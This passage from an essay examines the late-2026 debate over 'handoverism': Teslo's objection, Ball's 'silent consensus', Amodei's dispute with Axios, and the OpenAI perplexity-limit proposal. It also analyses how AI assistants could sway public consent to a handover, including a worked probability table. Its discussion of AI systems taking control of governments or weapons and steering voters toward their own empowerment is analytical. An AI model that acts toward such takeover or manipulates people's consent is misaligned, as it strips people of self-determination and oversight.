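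Teslo's objection is mainly about self-determination. She doesn't see what democracy would mean under an AI ruler, or where most of humanity would get to agree to one. An employee of a large AI company told her that a permanent loss of human power was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. She was struck by how casually he said it.

Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this attitude a "silent consensus". In the October lecture at Harvard where he questioned forecasts of mass unemployment, he said that much of the industry had accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said it was a consensus only "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, adds that the views are his own and not necessarily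 OpenAI's.

Ball's point matters because believing that AI rule is inevitable can help bring it about. Engineers who expect every rival to build a ruling AI have little reason to hold back, even if none of them wants one.

Individuals can give up in the same way. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recalls writing in an earlier essay that his artistic skills would always be minimal, partly because of AI. He also mentions a friend who spent a couple of days prompting Claude and got a world record in a category of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he had never run. Zhou had concluded that there was no point in learning to draw, though no machine prevented him from doing so. That was a change in his sense of meaning, and he now seems to regret it.

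### Whether humanism is only loyalty to a species

The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. The word comes from debates about animals, where it describes people who discount an animal's pain merely because the animal isn't human. Page's charge implies that favouring people over a machine would be a prejudice if the machine could think and feel.

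The philosopher Bernard Williams more or less accepted the description in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who decide, for good reasons, that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought people have no standpoint outside human life from which to assess that judgement, and that the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Peter Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence doubters. Singer seems right, because loyalty would explain why people fought the aliens without showing that the people ought to win.

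Teslo's objection doesn't depend on such loyalty. Indians didn't have to prove they were wiser than British administrators to claim independence. Anyone who can set their own aims by their own judgement, whatever they are made of, has a claim not to have those aims set by someone else. Democracies already apply this principle by giving a brilliant citizen one vote, like everybody else.

The principle could be a problem for humanists, because an AI that could set its own aims would have a similar claim. Keeping such an AI in a sealed data centre for years, as *AI 2040* recommends, would then be hard to justify. Suleyman would avoid the problem by not building AI that seems conscious. That may be sensible, but it would only work if other companies agreed.

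### The dispute of November 2026

Until autumn 2026, these arguments were mostly among people who worked on AI or wrote about it. Teslo published her essay on 11 November. The investor Bill Gurley recommended that people think about "handoverism" on 16 November, as Parekh reports, and OpenAI put Ball's essay on its website two days later. Anthropic went public that week, so the argument now also concerned one of the world's most valuable companies.

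On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this to the views of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should eventually go to AI. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps using values derived from people. A company slide from several years earlier described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

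But according to the same report, Amodei had said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and a spokesperson said Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills contrasted these views with those of rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

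Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions faster. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

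Amodei's main complaint was that the report had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end. He opposed the first. His examples of the second were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought more automation was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. But he wanted companies to slow down or stop when it threatened severe job losses, or when AI was helping to build its own successors without enough supervision.

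The distinction works less well for government, which consists largely of tasks, than it does for cars. Suppose one AI system drafts the rules for disability benefits, another decides the claims, and a third hears appeals and writes the summary that the minister reads. Each has completed a task from beginning to end, and nobody has voted to let AI govern. Yet a person who wanted to change how the country treats disabled people would have trouble finding a human who had decided it. Amodei's rule would need to limit how many connected tasks AI could take over, and it is not obvious where that limit should be.

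He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated phrases such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. This is partly true. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promises systems that remain under human control, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, predicts that most people could live more meaningful lives with AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI, like its competitors, was building agents to do more and more work unaided.

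Observers disagreed about how far to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with every public statement by Amodei that he knew of, and suspected that the report's references to "top AI executives" mostly reflected OpenAI's position. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. He also cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours a handover, though this is one newcomer's impression, not a survey result. Amodei publicly opposes rule by AI, but it is unclear whether the automation he supports would lead to it anyway.

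On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

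They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity is convenient because companies already calculate it, but it is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models already predicted the next piece of a text better than humans did.

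A perplexity limit would also fail to address much of the danger to people's beliefs. In the British experiments on political persuasion, post-training made models much more persuasive without making them better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still sell a far more persuasive assistant.

Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover has similar gaps. He expects the other plans to either fail or lead to something worse, and thinks the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use trustworthy AIs to watch the others and keep dangerous ones from getting ahead. Barak's plan also needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know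 a good way to set one.

By 1 December the dispute had reached the opinion pages of *Time*, where Marshall (2026) warned in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines.

### Agreeing with help from the machine

Almost everyone in the dispute wants people to make the decision. Altman and Brockman want society to determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Teslo wants humanity's consent, and even Alexander requires that people satisfy themselves first. But hundreds of millions of people now talk things over with AI assistants, which could influence what they decide about AI.

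Consent matters because it gives permission and because it is evidence that what people agree to is good for them. The permission can be valid even when someone with a stake in the decision helped them make it. A patient can validly consent to an operation because her surgeon explained it well, even though the surgeon earns money by operating. Her consent is valid because she knew whose advice she was taking and could have read about the operation elsewhere or asked another surgeon. If the surgeon had lied to her, or if every other source of advice had depended on him, her consent would count for much less.

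An example with invented numbers illustrates what happens to the evidence. Suppose a country holds a referendum on a handover that is equally likely to be good or bad. Voters who decide independently approve a good handover 90 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent of the time. If their AI assistants argue for the handover, they approve a good one 95 percent of the time and a bad one 80 percent. If the assistants argue against it, they approve a good one 20 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent.

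| How voters made up their minds | Result | Chance that the handover is good |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Yes | 82% |
| With assistants in favour | Yes | 54% |
| Independently | No | 11% |
| With assistants against | No | 46% |

A vote that goes the way the assistants were pushing, whether for or against the handover, is barely more reliable than a coin toss. If voters approved the handover although their assistants had argued against it, the chance that the handover was good would be 80 percent, almost as high as after an independent vote.

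*AI 2040* is open to this problem because AI also supplies the political will for its reforms. In Alexander's summary, voters and politicians use AI forecasters that can "assert convincingly" that the policies they recommend will go well. An excellent record would give people good reason to believe forecasts of growth or disease, where they can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. But nobody can build a record of predicting how a permanent handover turns out, because it would happen only once. People would trust the forecasters on the handover because of their record on ordinary questions, even though their ability to predict its outcome had not been tested.

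Humanists can't assume that their own side is free of influence. An assistant that a company has trained to respect human oversight may well argue for it when users ask. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) is an early example of exploring the issue by interviewing an assistant, in this case asking Claude how it would govern. The same post mentions a poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI making nearly all the decisions. Few people would agree to be pets, but a poll about a guardian that prevents nuclear war and leaves elections alone might get a different answer, even though both descriptions could fit the same arrangement.

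Altman told an interviewer in August that people should "deeply control the future" and that "Society and the model will evolve together". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) takes him to mean that social choices should steer AI. But if society and the model evolve together, the model also helps shape those choices.

Enhancement would help with this only if it improved people's judgement without replacing it. Suppose Joyce, the payroll clerk, has an implant. If it helps her recall what a salary survey found and notice a gap in an argument, she can better judge her assistant's advice. If it also ranks her options, and she experiences the ranking as her own preference, she can no longer compare its ranking with her own view. People who wrote with a biased writing assistant denied that it had affected them, even though they could see its suggestions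 on a screen. Joyce could switch off the ranking for a month and see whether she still wanted the same things, but the more of her thinking the implant had taken over, the less able she would be to judge.

### Whether anything would repair consent

One remedy is for some people to decide without AI. A country could convene dozens of citizens' assemblies, randomly assign AI advisers to half of them, and give the rest only human experts. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, voters would know that the advisers had made a difference. They still wouldn't know which half was right, since the AI might have given its assemblies accurate information that the experts had missed.

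An assembly free of AI would also struggle to judge whether an AI was safe. Alexander imagines AIs spending tens of billions of researcher-years on the problem. A million people working for a year could check at most one ten-thousandth of even ten billion years of such work. Mathematical proof might help, because a fairly simple program can check a very long proof, so nobody has to trust its author. *AI 2040* expresses hope for a kind of AI that researchers could prove safe. But a proof could show only that the AI met some written definition of "aligned". People would still have to judge whether the definition covered what they cared about, which an assembly of ordinary citizens could usefully debate.

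If people could take their authority back from the AI, a mistaken handover would affect some years rather than their whole future. They would need a legal right to take it back, officials who still knew how to govern, and the desire to do so after living for years with an AI that influenced what they wanted. A handover that expired every ten years unless voters renewed it would at least make human rule the default. But each renewal would raise the same doubts about consent, probably in a stronger form, because more voters would have grown up under the AI.

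Giving an AI control of the missiles is especially hard to reverse. An AI that must refuse a coup has to distinguish a coup from a lawful order to return the missiles. If a president demanded them after a disputed election, the AI would have to decide who the president was. That is a question about who governs, and it can't be separated from policy. People could write rules for such cases in advance, but the people who write constitutions have never foreseen every crisis.

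Handing control to AI could be an irreversible mistake. That is a reason to treat a doubtful refusal as safer than a doubtful consent, since people who refuse this year can agree next year. Alexander would answer that delay also has dangers, including war and secret AI projects, and he is right that refusing has risks. But a handover that really is safe will usually still be possible after a few more years of testing, unless the agreement that allowed the testing is about to collapse.

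Several competing AIs might repair consent better than a single trusted one. Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one that decides for everyone. If Joyce's assistant misled her about a handover, a rival company's assistant could point it out, and that company would have a commercial reason to allow this. Competition should work well against plain falsehoods, but less well against errors and interests that the rival assistants share.

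Competition could also push people into giving up control before they had agreed to do so. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", who observed that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever they set out to do. Suppose Joyce's hospital has a person review every important decision and the hospital across town doesn't. If the AI is good, Joyce's hospital will be slower and more expensive, and its managers will drop one review after another. They will have agreed to each step without ever being asked about the overall result. Only a rule that applied to both hospitals would prevent this, and it would need the support of voters, who would probably ask their AI assistants for advice about it.
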